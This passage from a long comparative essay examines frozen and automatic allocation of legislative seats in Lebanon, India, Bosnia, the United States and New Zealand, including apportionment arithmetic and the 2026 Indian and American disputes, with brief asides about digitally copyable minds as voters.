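| Armenian Orthodox | 5 | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.70 |
| Other Christians | 3 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.91 |
| **All Christians** | 64 | 50.0% | 35.4% | 1.41 |
| Sunnis | 27 | 21.1% | 29.2% | 0.72 |
| Shiites | 27 | 21.1% | 29.2% | 0.72 |
| Druze | 8 | 6.3% | 5.4% | 1.15 |
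| Alawites | 2 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.91 |
| **All Muslims** | 64 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 0.77 |

A later study by the firm put Christians at 30.6 per cent of Lebanese nationals in 2018, according to Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019). About 1.3 million of the 5.5 million nationals lived abroad, according to Zawya's *New data sheds light on population changes in Lebanon*. The Monthly (2025) gives the Christian share as 36 per cent. The magazine also describes that share as falling, so a rise of more than five points in seven years is unlikely, and the gap probably reflects the quality of the estimates. The 2025 article gives the Christian share in 1932 as 65 per cent, although the figures in its own census table work out to 59.

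Voter lists offer a partial check. *The Economist* obtained a set in 2016 after someone posted them on an Interior Ministry website, and The Nation reports that the voters were 29 per cent Shiite, 28 per cent Sunni and 21 per cent Maronite. The lists leave out children, however, and Muslim families have had more of them. Even the number of people living in the country is uncertain. *The Population of Lebanon* explains that local offices usually register people in their family's place of origin, wherever they live. The estimates agree that Muslims are now a clear majority of citizens, and they put the Christian representation ratio between 1.4 and 1.6.

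Politicians still fight over the size of each community, although it no longer affects how seats are divided. In 1994 the government naturalised 153,452 people by decree. Marriages and births later brought the total to 202,527, of whom 78.5 per cent were Muslim. An article on the website of the Lebanese Forces, a Christian party, put the figure at about 450,000. According to Hourani (2011), the Maronite League challenged the decree in August 1994, arguing that the government had given citizenship to people with no right to it instead of to emigrants' descendants. In 2015 parliament allowed descendants of emigrants to reclaim Lebanese nationality, and Christian parties hoped this would help restore the sectarian balance. By the time the law expired ten years later, published decrees had restored nationality to 943 people, 847 of them Christians. New citizens can still vote for deputies of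 any community, and either side may have been preparing for the next renegotiation of seats.

### The ratio and the war

The Israeli demographer Arnon Soffer argued in 1986, during the war, that demography was central to Lebanese politics. Christians had become a minority, and the division of power no longer matched the population. Picard rejects this "demographic obsession". In her view, Lebanon is not governed by majority rule, so adjusting the numbers could not by itself repair its political system.

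The timing also counts against the ratio as the main cause. It had been in place for 32 years when the war began, and if Maktabi is right about 1932, it had been unfair the whole time. Other things had changed more recently. Palestinian armed groups had moved their main base to Lebanon after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971, and Lebanese parties disagreed bitterly over whether to let these groups attack Israel from Lebanese soil. Poor families, many of them Shiites from the south, had crowded into suburbs around a rich capital. Syria sent in its army in 1976, and Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982.

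In February 1976, less than a year into the fighting, President Suleiman Frangieh announced a Syrian-backed reform plan that included an equal split of parliament between Christians and Muslims. The war went on for another fourteen years, which suggests that the ratio of seats was not the main thing people were fighting over. The plan also fell short of what the left-wing and Muslim alliance opposing Frangieh wanted, which was to abolish sectarian seats altogether. The Taif negotiators had to deal with militias, Syrian troops and the Israeli occupation as well as seats.

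The frozen ratio plausibly made the conflict worse. It gave Muslim parties a grievance they could state in numbers. They had no scheduled census to wait for and no lawful way to force a recalculation. The ratio probably helped determine who joined which side, but armed groups and foreign states better explain why the fighting started when it did and lasted so long.

### Reassurance and its price

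The best argument for fixed shares is that no community has to fear a census. A group that has fewer children, or whose young people emigrate, keeps its seats, and its rivals gain none by growing. Otherwise, a shrinking group might prefer to fight now rather than bargain later from a weaker position, a problem that game theorists study in models of shifting power. Jadaliyya argues that the Taif Accord made Lebanon the homeland of all its communities whatever their numbers, whereas the earlier settlement had rested on one community's claim to be the largest. Bosnia similarly reassures its communities by using its pre-war census of 1991 to share out public posts.

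Rabih Haber, who runs the polling company Statistics Lebanon, defended the arrangement to The Nation as a compromise between Christians and Muslims. If seats followed the actual population, he said, Muslims would keep a permanent majority and "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore". Other defenders point out that the civil war in neighbouring Syria did not set off another in Lebanon.

Maktabi calls the result "exclusionary stability". On the 2006 figures, a Sunni or Shiite citizen has about half the representation of a Maronite one. Resentment in the larger group grows with this gap and can threaten the guarantee. The Nation's account of the major changes is not encouraging. The Taif Accord followed fifteen years of war, and the 2008 Doha agreement, which gave Shiite parties more power, followed a political crisis.

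Any peaceful change needs the votes of deputies who hold their seats under the present division, and they have been reluctant to face voters even under the existing terms. The last general election was in 2022. On 9 March 2026, two months before the next was due, parliament extended its own term by two years because of the war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Shiite party and armed movement. Yeniçağ's *Lübnan'da seçimlere savaş engeli*, citing the Lebanese press, reports a vote of 76 to 41 with four abstentions. Samir Geagea, who leads the Lebanese Forces, accused some parties of clinging to power, and his bloc proposed a six-month delay, according to Outlook India's *Lebanon Extends Parliament Term by Two Years*. Parliament had already postponed elections in 2013, 2014 and 2017, according to AFP's *Lebanon postpones parliamentary elections by two years* (2026). By October 2026 politicians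 were discussing a further extension to 2030, though Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or agreement. The equal division of seats was not at issue in these disputes over election timing.

Since the equal split of seats between Christians and Muslims no longer depends on population figures, Lebanon could hold a census without changing the seats. Marc Farra, a programmer who helped to map the voter lists, suggests that an outside body the public trusts could carry it out. Maktabi thinks that people exaggerate the danger and that a census "will not make a revolution". Haber told The Nation that his company already has a complete count of Lebanese citizens, village by village, but he would not let the reporter see it.

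## India's freeze on seats, adopted to avoid rewarding population growth

India froze its states' shares of seats so that faster population growth would not bring a state more power. Of the freezes described so far, only India's had this aim, which makes it the closest human precedent for a society in which some members could multiply by copying.

### The amendments of 1976 and 2001

For its first quarter-century, the Indian republic tied seats to population. Commissions redivided the seats after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971, and the house grew from 494 members to 522 and then 543 (Patel 2026, *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*). Under this rule, a state that persuaded its families to have fewer children, as the national government was pressing states to do, could expect to lose influence to a state that had not tried.

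In 1976 Indira Gandhi's government, ruling under a state of emergency, passed the 42nd Amendment to the constitution. It froze each state's number of seats, based on the 1971 census, until the first census after 2000. The Janata Party defeated her the following year and repealed much of the amendment but, as Patel notes, kept the freeze. In 2001 the 84th Amendment extended it to the first census after 2026. In the official statement of reasons, the government called the extension a "motivational measure" to help state governments stabilise their populations.

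The freeze applies only to the number of seats each state has. A commission could still redraw the constituencies within a state to even out their populations, and the one that finished in 2008 did so using the 2001 census. A growing city could therefore gain seats from the surrounding countryside, but its state's total stayed the same.

### How the freeze removes the reward

Suppose two states have 10 million people and 10 seats each, and one of them doubles its population. Under an indexed rule that keeps the total at 20 seats, the growing state gets 13 and the other gets 7. Each member then represents roughly 1.5 million people, so votes in both states lose weight. Under a freeze, each state keeps 10 seats, and only votes in the growing state lose weight, because its members now represent 2 million people each while the other state's members still represent 1 million.

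India's population kept growing after the freeze removed the political reward for growth. Uttar Pradesh had 83.8 million people in 1971 and 199.8 million in 2011, according to Onmanorama (2026), with 80 seats throughout. Few parents probably considered their state's seats in parliament when deciding whether to have another child. If the freeze changed anyone's behaviour, it was that of state governments, which run clinics and schools. Even there, its effect is hard to separate from other causes. The Indian Express editorial *Delimitation is about federalism vs franchise* attributes the fall in fertility to economic development and social security, which would have lowered fertility even without a freeze.

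Rewarding population growth with seats, or removing that reward, could influence a digital mind deciding whether to copy itself far more than it ever influenced a family in Bihar deciding whether to have another child. Copying could be quick and inexpensive, and whoever decided to make the copy might control how it voted.

### People per member in four states

In 1971 a vote carried almost the same weight in the north as in the south. The table shows how many people each member of the Lok Sabha represented then and in 2011. The last column gives estimates for 2029 from *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance*, by Milan Vaishnav and Andy Robaina of the Carnegie Endowment, in the Hindustan Times. The government hopes to have enlarged the house by half by then.

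| State | Seats now | People per member, 1971 | People per member, 2011 | People per member, 2029 (larger house) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 1.05 million | 2.50 million | 2.1 million |
| Bihar | 40 | 1.05 million | 2.60 million | 2.3 million |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 1.06 million | 1.85 million | 1.3 million |
| Kerala | 20 | 1.07 million | 1.67 million | 1.2 million |

A larger house lowers the number of people per seat in every state but does not make votes in different states more equal. A Keralite's vote was worth about 1.6 times a Bihari's in 2011. Vaishnav and Robaina expect this ratio to reach 1.9 in 2029 and 2.4 in 2051, though they call the 2051 projections highly speculative.

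Surya and Sriram show that if India went back to its original rule, with 543 seats and the 2011 census, Uttar Pradesh would go from 80 seats to 89, Bihar from 40 to 46 and Rajasthan from 25 to 30. Tamil Nadu would fall from 39 to 32 and Kerala from 20 to 15. The freeze has denied the three northern states these twenty extra seats, which would have rewarded their population growth. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Implications of increasing the size of the Lok Sabha*, members from Uttar Pradesh and Bihar alone would make up 25 per cent of the house instead of 22.

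### The bill that failed in April 2026

The freeze was due to end with the census now under way, and a 2023 constitutional amendment gave the government a more urgent reason to act. The amendment reserved a third of the seats for women, but only after officials had redrawn the constituencies using the next census, and they could not do that before the 2029 election. The government proposed to use the 2011 census instead, and to enlarge the house so that reserving seats for women would not leave fewer for men.

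The government introduced the Constitution (131st Amendment) Bill on 16 April. The bill ended the freeze, restored the division of seats by population and raised the maximum size of the house from 550 to 850. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his home minister, Amit Shah, assured the southern states that they would not lose out. But the bills did not explain how the government would keep this promise, as The Indian Express (2026) observed. On the text alone, Tamil Nadu stood to lose about a fifth of its share of seats and Kerala about a quarter.

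A constitutional amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. On 17 April, 298 members voted for the bill and 230 against, which left it 54 votes short. According to Hindustan Times (2026), it was the first constitutional amendment from the government to fail in the Lok Sabha since Modi's alliance came to power in 2014.

### The bill that passed in December

The government returned in late November with the 132nd Amendment Bill and a companion bill on redrawing constituencies. This time it wrote the promise into the text, giving every state the same 50 per cent increase in seats and fixing each state's share until 2051. A commission would redraw constituencies within each state using the latest published census, which would be the 2011 census unless the new figures come out first.

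The Lok Sabha passed the bill on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, ten more than the bill needed. The upper house, the Rajya Sabha, followed on 3 December by 177 to 65. The DMK, a party from Tamil Nadu that had opposed the April bill, now supported the government. According to Mint (2026), the DMK's leader, M.K. Stalin, had obtained written commitments that his state would keep its 7.18 per cent of the seats and that the 1971 base would remain in use for another 25 years.

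The next table compares the seats the four states would get under this bill with what they would get if the same number of seats were allocated using 2011 census populations. The census-based figures come from Surya and Sriram.

| State | Seats now | 50 per cent more for every state | Larger house divided by 2011 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 120 | 133 |
| Bihar | 40 | 60 | 69 |
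| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 59 | 48 |
| Kerala | 20 | 30 | 22 |

Uttar Pradesh and Bihar would have 22 fewer members between them than their populations justify, yet they hardly protested. Vaishnav and Robaina attribute this mainly to party politics, since Modi's party, the BJP, governs most of the northern states. They also cite the policy scholar Pranay Kotasthane's suggestion that southern leaders may care more about keeping seats than northern leaders do about gaining them, which fits the American votes of the 1920s.

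Some reports, including Hindustan Times' *Delimitation bills passed after marathon Parliament sitting* (2026), give the new size of the house as 850. That is the constitutional ceiling, with 815 members from states and 35 from union territories, which the central government administers. Increasing 543 seats by half gives 814.5. The exact total depends on rounding, because many states have an odd number of seats and the bills do not specify how to round the halves. A map that the government circulated shows them rounded up for Tamil Nadu, Andhra Pradesh, Punjab and Telangana. If the commission did the same everywhere, the house would have about 825 members.

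### Ratification, and what happens without it

The amendment is not yet law. Because it changes the representation of states in Parliament, at least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must ratify it before the president can sign it. Each can ratify it by a simple majority, and the constitution sets no deadline, according to Outlook India's *Delimitation Bills Passed By Parliament, But Implementation Is Still Far Off* (2026).

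No state appears to have ratified the 132nd Amendment Bill by 4 December 2026, when the upper house's secretariat was reported to have sent the states its request to do so (IANS, *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026*, 2026). Rajasthan's law minister had just said that he wanted his state to be the first (IANS, *Rajasthan govt plans session in Assembly to pass delimitation, women reservation bills*, 2026), and Chhattisgarh had called a special session for 7 and 8 December (The New Indian Express, *Chhattisgarh to convene special Assembly session on December 7-8*, 2026). The government's side should find 14 states without much trouble. It already governs more than half of the states (commentary in Hindustan Times, *Historic delimitation bill will fix map, but imbalance will remain*, 2026).

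If ratification failed, the existing text would apply, and the freeze would end with the first census after 2026. Doing nothing would eventually bring back the indexed rule, so the slow-growing states are the ones that need a vote to prevent this. In Westminster before 1832 and Washington after 1920, by contrast, doing nothing kept the old distribution of seats.

Parliament first set the freeze to last about 25 years, extended it for another 25 in 2001, and has now voted to extend it to 2051. Each extension makes the next expiry harder to accept because the states it protects would lose more seats, so an expiry date does little to ensure that such a freeze ends. Vaishnav and Robaina calculate that in 2029 Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Andhra Pradesh will have 31 more seats in the larger house than their populations justify, and 41 more by 2051.

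### Whose claim is stronger

The southern parties argue that their states followed national policy by lowering their birth rates, and that their wealth increases what they contribute to the national budget. They say taking seats away would punish that success. They also see India as a federation in which each state has its own claim to be heard. The editorial in The Indian Express adds that the number of southern seats mattered less in the decades before 2014, when national governments were coalitions that southern parties could put in power or bring down. A single dominant party needs southern votes less, so the number of southern seats matters more.

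The case for the northern states rests on the constitution's promise of roughly equal constituencies, which was meant to give a vote in Bihar the same value as a vote anywhere else. Sanjeer Alam, of the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies in Delhi, told Ashraf (2026), in *Delimitation Can't Be Challenged Once It Is Approved*, that a uniform 50 per cent increase in seats would almost remove the point of redrawing the map. Redrawing constituencies within states corrects some inequality, but a vote in a crowded northern state will still count for less.

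The northern case seems stronger the longer the freeze lasts. The argument from restraint treats a state as one agent that made a choice and should live with the result. But the people who now have the lighter votes are mostly not the people who made the choice. Even if everyone counted in Uttar Pradesh in 1971 had still been alive and living there in 2011, they would have made up only 42 per cent of its population. Their children and grandchildren did not decide to be born in a state with weak clinics and schools. (A newly made copy of a digital mind could make the same complaint, because the decision to create it was someone else's.)

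The southern states still have a claim to compensation, but a government could compensate them with something other than seats. Vaishnav and Robaina favour a bargain that settles tax revenue and representation together, because southern leaders are unlikely to give up seats without better terms on how the national government shares out taxes. Such payments could have a limit and an end date. In practice, a frozen share of seats has neither, and its value to a southern voter rises every year, even if the voter's state does nothing more to slow its population growth.

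Fixed shares also protect the southern states less than they seem to. The Rajya Sabha, whose members the state legislatures mostly elect, will stay at no more than 250 members while the lower house grows by half. When the two houses disagree on an ordinary bill, the government can call a joint sitting and decide it by a combined vote. Surya and Sriram calculate that, with the larger Lok Sabha, a government with 56 per cent of the lower house could override an opposition that held two-thirds of the upper one. Tamil Nadu would keep its 7.18 per cent of the lower house, but the chamber that represents the states would have less influence.

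### Bosnia's census of 1991

A group's share of the population rises when it gains members or when other groups lose them. India froze its seats to avoid rewarding population growth, while Bosnia and Herzegovina fixed its population base so that a group would not gain representation from other groups' losses.

During the 1992–1995 war, armed forces drove about half of Bosnia's people from their homes, in many places to make a territory ethnically uniform. Annex 7 of the Dayton peace agreement gave them the right to return and recover their property. The agreement also left the country divided into two largely self-governing parts, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Serb-dominated Republika Srpska. If either part had allocated public jobs according to the ethnic makeup of its post-war population, the groups that had carried out expulsions would have gained posts as a result.

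In April 2002 the High Representative, the international official who oversees the peace settlement, added a rule against this to the constitutions of both parts of the country. Public institutions had to employ Bosniaks, Croats, Serbs and others in proportion to the 1991 census, the last before the war, until Annex 7 was fully carried out. The territory that became Republika Srpska was about 55 per cent Serb and 28 per cent Bosniak in 1991. By the 2013 census it was more than 80 per cent Serb and about 14 per cent Bosniak. The rule therefore entitles Bosniaks there to a share of public posts roughly twice their share of the 2013 population.

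However, a quota does not make displaced people return. Many families recovered their houses, sold them and stayed where they had resettled, so in many places too few people from the expelled groups apply to fill the posts reserved for them. There is also no workable way to end the rule, because the constitutions do not specify who decides that Annex 7 has been fully carried out, or by what test.

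Bosnians also disputed the results of the 2013 census, the first since the war. Republika Srpska's government rejected them, saying that the statisticians had counted people who no longer lived in the country. In December 2018 the state election commission nevertheless used the results to distribute seats in the Federation's upper house among its cantons, after the Constitutional Court had struck down the earlier method. Bosniak parties objected that this abandoned the 1991 base before the refugees had returned. The decision covered only those seats and did not change the constitutional rule on public posts.

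## Automatic reapportionment and disputes over who is counted

A legislature that does not trust itself to vote on its own seats can pass a law that fixes a count, a formula and a date in advance. Officials then apply the law after every census, whether or not the members like the result. The United States has done this since 1929.

### How seats move between American states

During the deadlock of the 1920s, the old seats stayed in place whenever Congress failed to act. The Reapportionment Act of 1929 reversed that default, so that the recalculated seats take effect unless Congress passes a law to stop them. The procedure now has four steps:

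1. The Census Bureau counts each state's residents as of 1 April in every year ending in zero. The Secretary of Commerce has nine months to report the totals to the president.
2. Early in the next Congress, the president sends it a statement of each state's population and the number of members due to it. Under the U.S. Code's *Reapportionment of Representatives* (2017), officials work out these numbers by dividing the existing total of seats by the method of equal proportions, with at least one seat for every state.
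3. The Clerk of the House then has 15 days to notify the states, as Kromkowski (1991) describes.
4. The states redraw their districts for the election in the year ending in two. Congress' *1941 Apportionment Act* (1941) contains a fallback for a state that loses seats and does not redraw, which is to elect all its members statewide.

John Rankin of Mississippi, a state that stood to lose a seat, objected to letting the executive branch calculate the apportionment. He said it would surrender "one of the sacred principles of legislative government", according to Gasaway's *scale and the electoral college*. John Tilson, the Republican majority leader, called the calculation "a purely ministerial duty", meaning one that leaves the official no choice. Tilson was right about the arithmetic. Seats have moved on schedule after every census since 1930 without members having to vote on them.

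Congress could have made the size of the House follow the population automatically too. The historian Dan Bouk told KPBS (2021) that it kept 435 seats because a group of leaders insisted that the House could not grow. The Cooper Center's *Is congressional representation keeping pace with population growth?* explains that the number has stayed at 435, apart from a temporary rise to 437 when Alaska and Hawaii became states, because Congress has passed no law to change it. The average member represented about 210,000 people after the 1910 census and about 761,000 after the 2020 census.

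The margin for a seat can be very small. Seven House seats moved between states after the 2020 census. New York lost one of them, and would have kept it if the Census Bureau had counted 89 more people there and the other states' counts had stayed the same.

### One seat for Arkansas

The 1929 law required officials to reuse the method of the previous apportionment unless Congress intervened. After the 1930 census this made no difference, since the Webster method and equal proportions gave identical results. After the 1940 census, the Webster method, which was the default, gave Michigan 18 members and Arkansas six, while equal proportions shifted one seat, giving Michigan 17 and Arkansas seven.

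Arkansas reliably elected Democrats, and Michigan often elected Republicans. In November 1941, the Democratic majority passed a law that adopted the method of equal proportions and applied it to the apportionment already under way. Members voted almost entirely by party, except that Michigan's Democrats opposed the bill. The U.S. Code's *Number of Representatives from each State in 78th and subsequent Congresses* still refers to the president's statement of 8 January 1941.

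So a majority could still change the result to suit itself under the automatic rule, but doing so was harder. Members had to pass a new law in public to move one seat, whereas in the 1920s they could keep a dozen seats in place by doing nothing. Congress has used five formulas, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Case for Enlarging the House of Representatives*, and has kept the same one since 1941. Montana, which lost one of its two seats after the 1990 census, asked the Supreme Court to strike down that formula, equal proportions, but the justices unanimously refused.

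### Equal proportions, worked by hand

Officials first give every state one seat. They then hand out the remaining seats one at a time. Each goes to the state that has the highest priority value at that moment:

$$\text{priority value} = \frac{P}{\sqrt{n(n+1)}}$$

Here *P* is the state's population and *n* is the number of seats it already has. Each new seat raises *n* and lowers the state's claim to another. Suppose ten seats are to be divided among state A, with 645,000 people, B, with 210,000, and C, with 145,000. Exact proportionality would give A 6.45 seats, B 2.10 and C 1.45.

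| Seat | Goes to | Winning priority value | Seats so far (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | one each | none needed | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | A | 645,000 / √2 = 456,084 | 2, 1, 1 |
| 5 | A | 645,000 / √6 = 263,320 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 6 | A | 645,000 / √12 = 186,195 | 4, 1, 1 |
| 7 | B | 210,000 / √2 = 148,492 | 4, 2, 1 |
| 8 | A | 645,000 / √20 = 144,226 | 5, 2, 1 |
| 9 | A | 645,000 / √30 = 117,760 | 6, 2, 1 |
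| 10 | C | 145,000 / √2 = 102,530 | 6, 2, 2 |

A's claim to a seventh seat was 645,000 / √42, or 99,526, so C narrowly won the last seat. The Webster method divides by *n* + ½ instead of the square root. Under it, A would have won that seat, with 645,000 / 6.5, or 99,231, against C's 145,000 / 1.5, or 96,667.

Edward Huntington designed the method of equal proportions to make the number of people per member as equal as possible, measured as a ratio between states. With six seats for A and two for C, each A member represents 107,500 people and each C member 72,500, a ratio of 1.48 to one. Moving C's second seat to A would change those figures to 92,143 and 145,000, a ratio of 1.57 to one, so equal proportions leaves the seat with C. The Webster method instead minimizes the difference between states in members per person, and by that measure A should get the seat. Both measures of equality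 are reasonable, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing between them.

If A's population rose by about 3 per cent to 664,500 and the others stayed the same, A would take the tenth seat from C under equal proportions too.

### What no formula can do

Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved in *Fair Representation* (1982) that no apportionment formula can always meet two conditions once there are at least four states and at least three more seats than states. The first is that each state gets its exact entitlement rounded either down or up, so a state entitled to 5.01 seats gets five or six. The second is that a state that grows never loses a seat to a state that shrinks.

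A pair of censuses adapted from their proof shows this. Four states share seven seats, with no guaranteed minimum. Populations are in thousands.

| State | First census | Exact entitlement | Second census | Exact entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5,010 | 5.01 | 5,070 | 3.99 |
| X | 664 | 0.66 | 2,530 | 1.99 |
| Y | 664 | 0.66 | 640 | 0.50 |
| Z | 662 | 0.66 | 654 | 0.51 |

Any formula that meets the rounding condition and never gives a smaller state more seats than a larger one must give W at least five seats after the first census. That leaves at most two for the other three states, so Z, the smallest, gets none. After the second census, W can have no more than four seats and X no more than two. At least one seat remains for Y and Z, and Z is now the larger of them, so Z must get at least one. W therefore loses at least one seat despite gaining 60,000 people, and Z gains at least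 one despite losing 8,000.

Whoever writes the rule must therefore choose which fault to accept. In the later nineteenth century Congress mostly used a method that meets the rounding condition by giving each state its entitlement rounded down, then giving the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractions. After the 1880 census, the Census Office's chief clerk noticed that this method gave Alabama eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300. Equal proportions and the Webster method never move a seat from a growing state to a shrinking one, but they occasionally leave a state a full seat or more away from its exact entitlement. Balinski and Young estimated that this would happen in well under 1 per cent of apportionments for populations like those of the American states. The problem in the table arises because X nearly quadrupled between censuses. No American state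 grows that fast now, but a population that could copy itself might.

### New Zealand's Māori seats

New Zealand first fixed the number of Māori seats in its parliament and then tied it to population. Parliament created four Māori electorates in 1867 as a five-year measure and later made them permanent. Settlers had 72 seats at the time, and Māori would have had 14 to 16 in proportion to their population. The number of Māori seats stayed at four for more than a century, while the house grew and the Māori population fell and then recovered. In 1975 a Labour government passed a law tying the number to population, but the National government that followed repealed it before it took effect.

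A royal commission in 1986 recommended proportional representation and suggested that the separate seats would then be unnecessary. Many Māori disagreed. Parliament kept the seats in the Electoral Act of 1993 and tied their number to the Māori electoral population. Government statisticians now calculate it after each census:

- The South Island always has 16 general seats. Dividing its general electoral population by 16 gives the quota, the number of people per seat for the whole country.
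- Adults of Māori descent choose whether to enrol on the Māori roll or the general roll. The statisticians take the proportion who chose the Māori roll and apply it to everyone of Māori descent, including children and people who have not enrolled. The result is the Māori electoral population.
- They divide that population by the quota and round to the nearest whole number.

In round figures close to recent ones, a South Island general electoral population of 1,120,000 gives a quota of 70,000. If a million people are of Māori descent and half of the enrolled adults among them are on the Māori roll, the Māori electoral population is 500,000, which gives 7.14, rounded to seven seats. If 60 per cent chose the Māori roll, the Māori electoral population would be 600,000, which would give 8.57, rounded to nine seats (ignoring the small effect on the South Island's total).

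The number of Māori seats rose to five at the 1996 election, six in 1999 and seven in 2002, and was still seven in 2023. Since people of Māori descent can choose their roll, an enrolment campaign can add seats, just as births can. Children are counted in proportion to the adults' choices of roll. Only voters on the Māori roll elect these members, so other communities cannot decide who wins, whereas they can for Lebanon's Christian seats.

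The effect on the balance of parties is smaller than the count of seats suggests, because a party's strength in Parliament depends mostly on its share of the nationwide party vote. But a party keeps every electorate it wins, even if its vote entitles it to fewer seats. In 2023 Te Pāti Māori, the Māori party, won six of the seven Māori seats. Its share of the party vote, about 3 per cent, entitled it to only four, so Parliament grew by two members.

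New Zealand's Parliament could freeze the number of Māori seats or abolish them by an ordinary majority, because the section of law that sets their number has no special protection. Changing the South Island's 16 seats, by contrast, takes three-quarters of Parliament or a referendum.

In Britain, under an act of 2020, the proposals of the independent boundary commissions take effect without a vote of MPs.

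### Seats for people who could not vote

When an automatic rule assigns seats by population, the obvious way for a politician to seek more seats is to change who is counted. Americans were already disputing this at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Delegates from slaveholding states wanted to count enslaved people in full, which would have given their states more seats, while many northern delegates wanted to leave them out. The convention settled on adding three-fifths of the number of enslaved people to the number of free people.

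In the 1790 census, Virginia had 454,983 free inhabitants and Pennsylvania had 430,636, a difference of about 6 per cent. Virginia also had 292,627 enslaved people, and Pennsylvania had 3,737. Under the three-fifths clause, Virginia's population for apportionment was about 630,600 and Pennsylvania's was about 432,900. In the House that first met in 1793, Virginia had 19 members and Pennsylvania had 13. The historian Garry Wills, in his 2003 book on Thomas Jefferson and the slave power, counts 47 members from the slaveholding states in that House and estimates that there would have been 33 if only free people had counted. The clause also gave these states more electoral votes for president.

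Each additional enslaved person counted under the three-fifths clause gave slaveholders more political power, though people sometimes read the fraction as a measure of how much the framers valued an enslaved person. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania told the convention that a Georgian who went to Africa and carried off people into bondage would gain more votes in the new government than a Pennsylvanian who found the practice horrifying. The rule rewarded enslavers for increasing the number of people they enslaved. The closest parallel among digital minds would be an owner who made instances, controlled them and spoke for them politically.

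After emancipation, the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, replaced the three-fifths clause with a count of "the whole number of persons in each State", leaving out only "Indians not taxed". This increased the southern states' counted population, since a freed person now counted as one instead of three-fifths. When those states later stopped most Black citizens from voting, white southerners had even more seats per voter than before the war. Congress has never applied the amendment's penalty for denying the vote.

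### The American dispute over noncitizens

The 1929 law gives the president no say over the formula, but the count depends on judgments about who lives where. In 1990 the Census Bureau assigned military and civilian defence staff stationed abroad to their home states, which moved a seat from Massachusetts to Washington. Massachusetts sued and lost in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). The Supreme Court accepted that the president had no discretion over the arithmetic but held that he could still direct the Secretary of Commerce on the policy decisions behind the count.

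Donald Trump's administration is using that power to change the apportionment base. No census has left out residents because of their immigration status, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Michigan Public, 2026). In his first term, Trump tried to subtract people without legal status from the 2020 totals. The Supreme Court declined to rule on whether he could (NPR, 2026). Pandemic delays pushed the apportionment into Joe Biden's term, and Biden dropped the plan, according to Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026).

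In September 2026 the bureau proposed to count only citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders). This would exclude undocumented immigrants and many people who live in the country lawfully, including students and workers on visas. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it would also exclude refugees and asylum seekers. Some Republicans in Congress want to move faster. According to UA.News' *Trump proposes excluding some noncitizens from census*, a bill from Representative Andrew Clyde, with 42 co-sponsors, would reapportion the seats without counting noncitizens before the 2028 elections.

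The Census Bureau's legal argument for leaving them out starts from the phrase "in each State", which the first census law, in 1790, interpreted as the place where a person usually resides. The bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) quotes the remark in *Franklin* that usual residence can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place", and concludes that people who may not stay permanently lack a sufficient tie. It also points out that physical presence has never been enough, citing the 2020 census, which did not count foreign tourists and business visitors.

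A second argument concerns incentives. AMAC, a conservative association for older Americans, contends in *Are Democrats Already Trying to Rig the 2030 Census?* (2026) that counting undocumented immigrants encourages states to shelter them from deportation, because each one adds to the state's claim to seats and federal money. India justified its freeze with the same argument, applied to births instead of migration.

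The third argument is about the weight of votes. If two districts have equal populations but one has more residents who cannot vote, each voter there has more influence on who wins. *Missouri drops GOP-led bid to rig elections* (Rivas, 2026) describes how Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, sued the bureau, arguing that states with large immigrant populations gained at Missouri's expense. She withdrew the suit in September, after the administration had proposed much of what she wanted.

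**The case for counting them.** Opponents of exclusion point to the word "persons" in the amendment. The text mentions neither citizenship nor immigration status, and its drafters could have written in other exceptions, as they did for "Indians not taxed". In 1866 Congress considered dividing seats by the number of voters and rejected the idea, partly because states with many immigrants would have lost representation. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, told the bureau that every census since 1790 had counted people where they live, regardless of citizenship.

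Opponents also dispute the premise that seats belong to voters. They point out that children are counted although they cannot vote, that members of Congress deal with the problems of all their constituents, and that noncitizens pay taxes and live under the laws Congress passes. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016) when it allowed Texas to draw state legislative districts of equal total population. The justices did not decide whether a state could equalise the number of voters instead.

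A narrower base may also be harder to count. Michigan Public reports that the bureau's research suggests a citizenship question would probably make the census less accurate. The 2020 census already missed about 5 per cent of Hispanic residents, according to a government audit cited in Education Week's *Changes to Census Could Affect School Funding, Programs* (2026).

The bureau's reading of *Franklin* seems weak. The justices allowed officials to add people who were away from home but had kept their ties to it, which does not imply that officials may subtract people who are at home. The allegiance test also gives odd results. It would count a green-card holder who arrived last month and is a citizen of another country, but not an engineer with American children who has lived in Ohio for ten years on work visas.

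The incentive argument is sound in principle, but the gain in seats is small. In 2020 the Pew Research Center estimated that leaving out undocumented immigrants would move three seats, with California, Florida and Texas losing one each and Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio gaining one each. A New York Times analysis of the new proposal, as reported by UA.News, also found that three seats would move, from Florida, Rhode Island and Texas to Minnesota, Ohio and Oregon. Both estimates are far below the 20 to 30 Democratic seats that Stephen Miller, a senior aide to Trump, has claimed exist only because of undocumented immigrants. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration, gives a figure of 17 seats, but for the effect of all immigration, legal and illegal. Texas and Florida, which lose seats in both three-seat estimates, vote Republican, and a 2025 study described by Roll Call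 found that excluding undocumented immigrants would have had a roughly neutral effect on control of the House since 1980.

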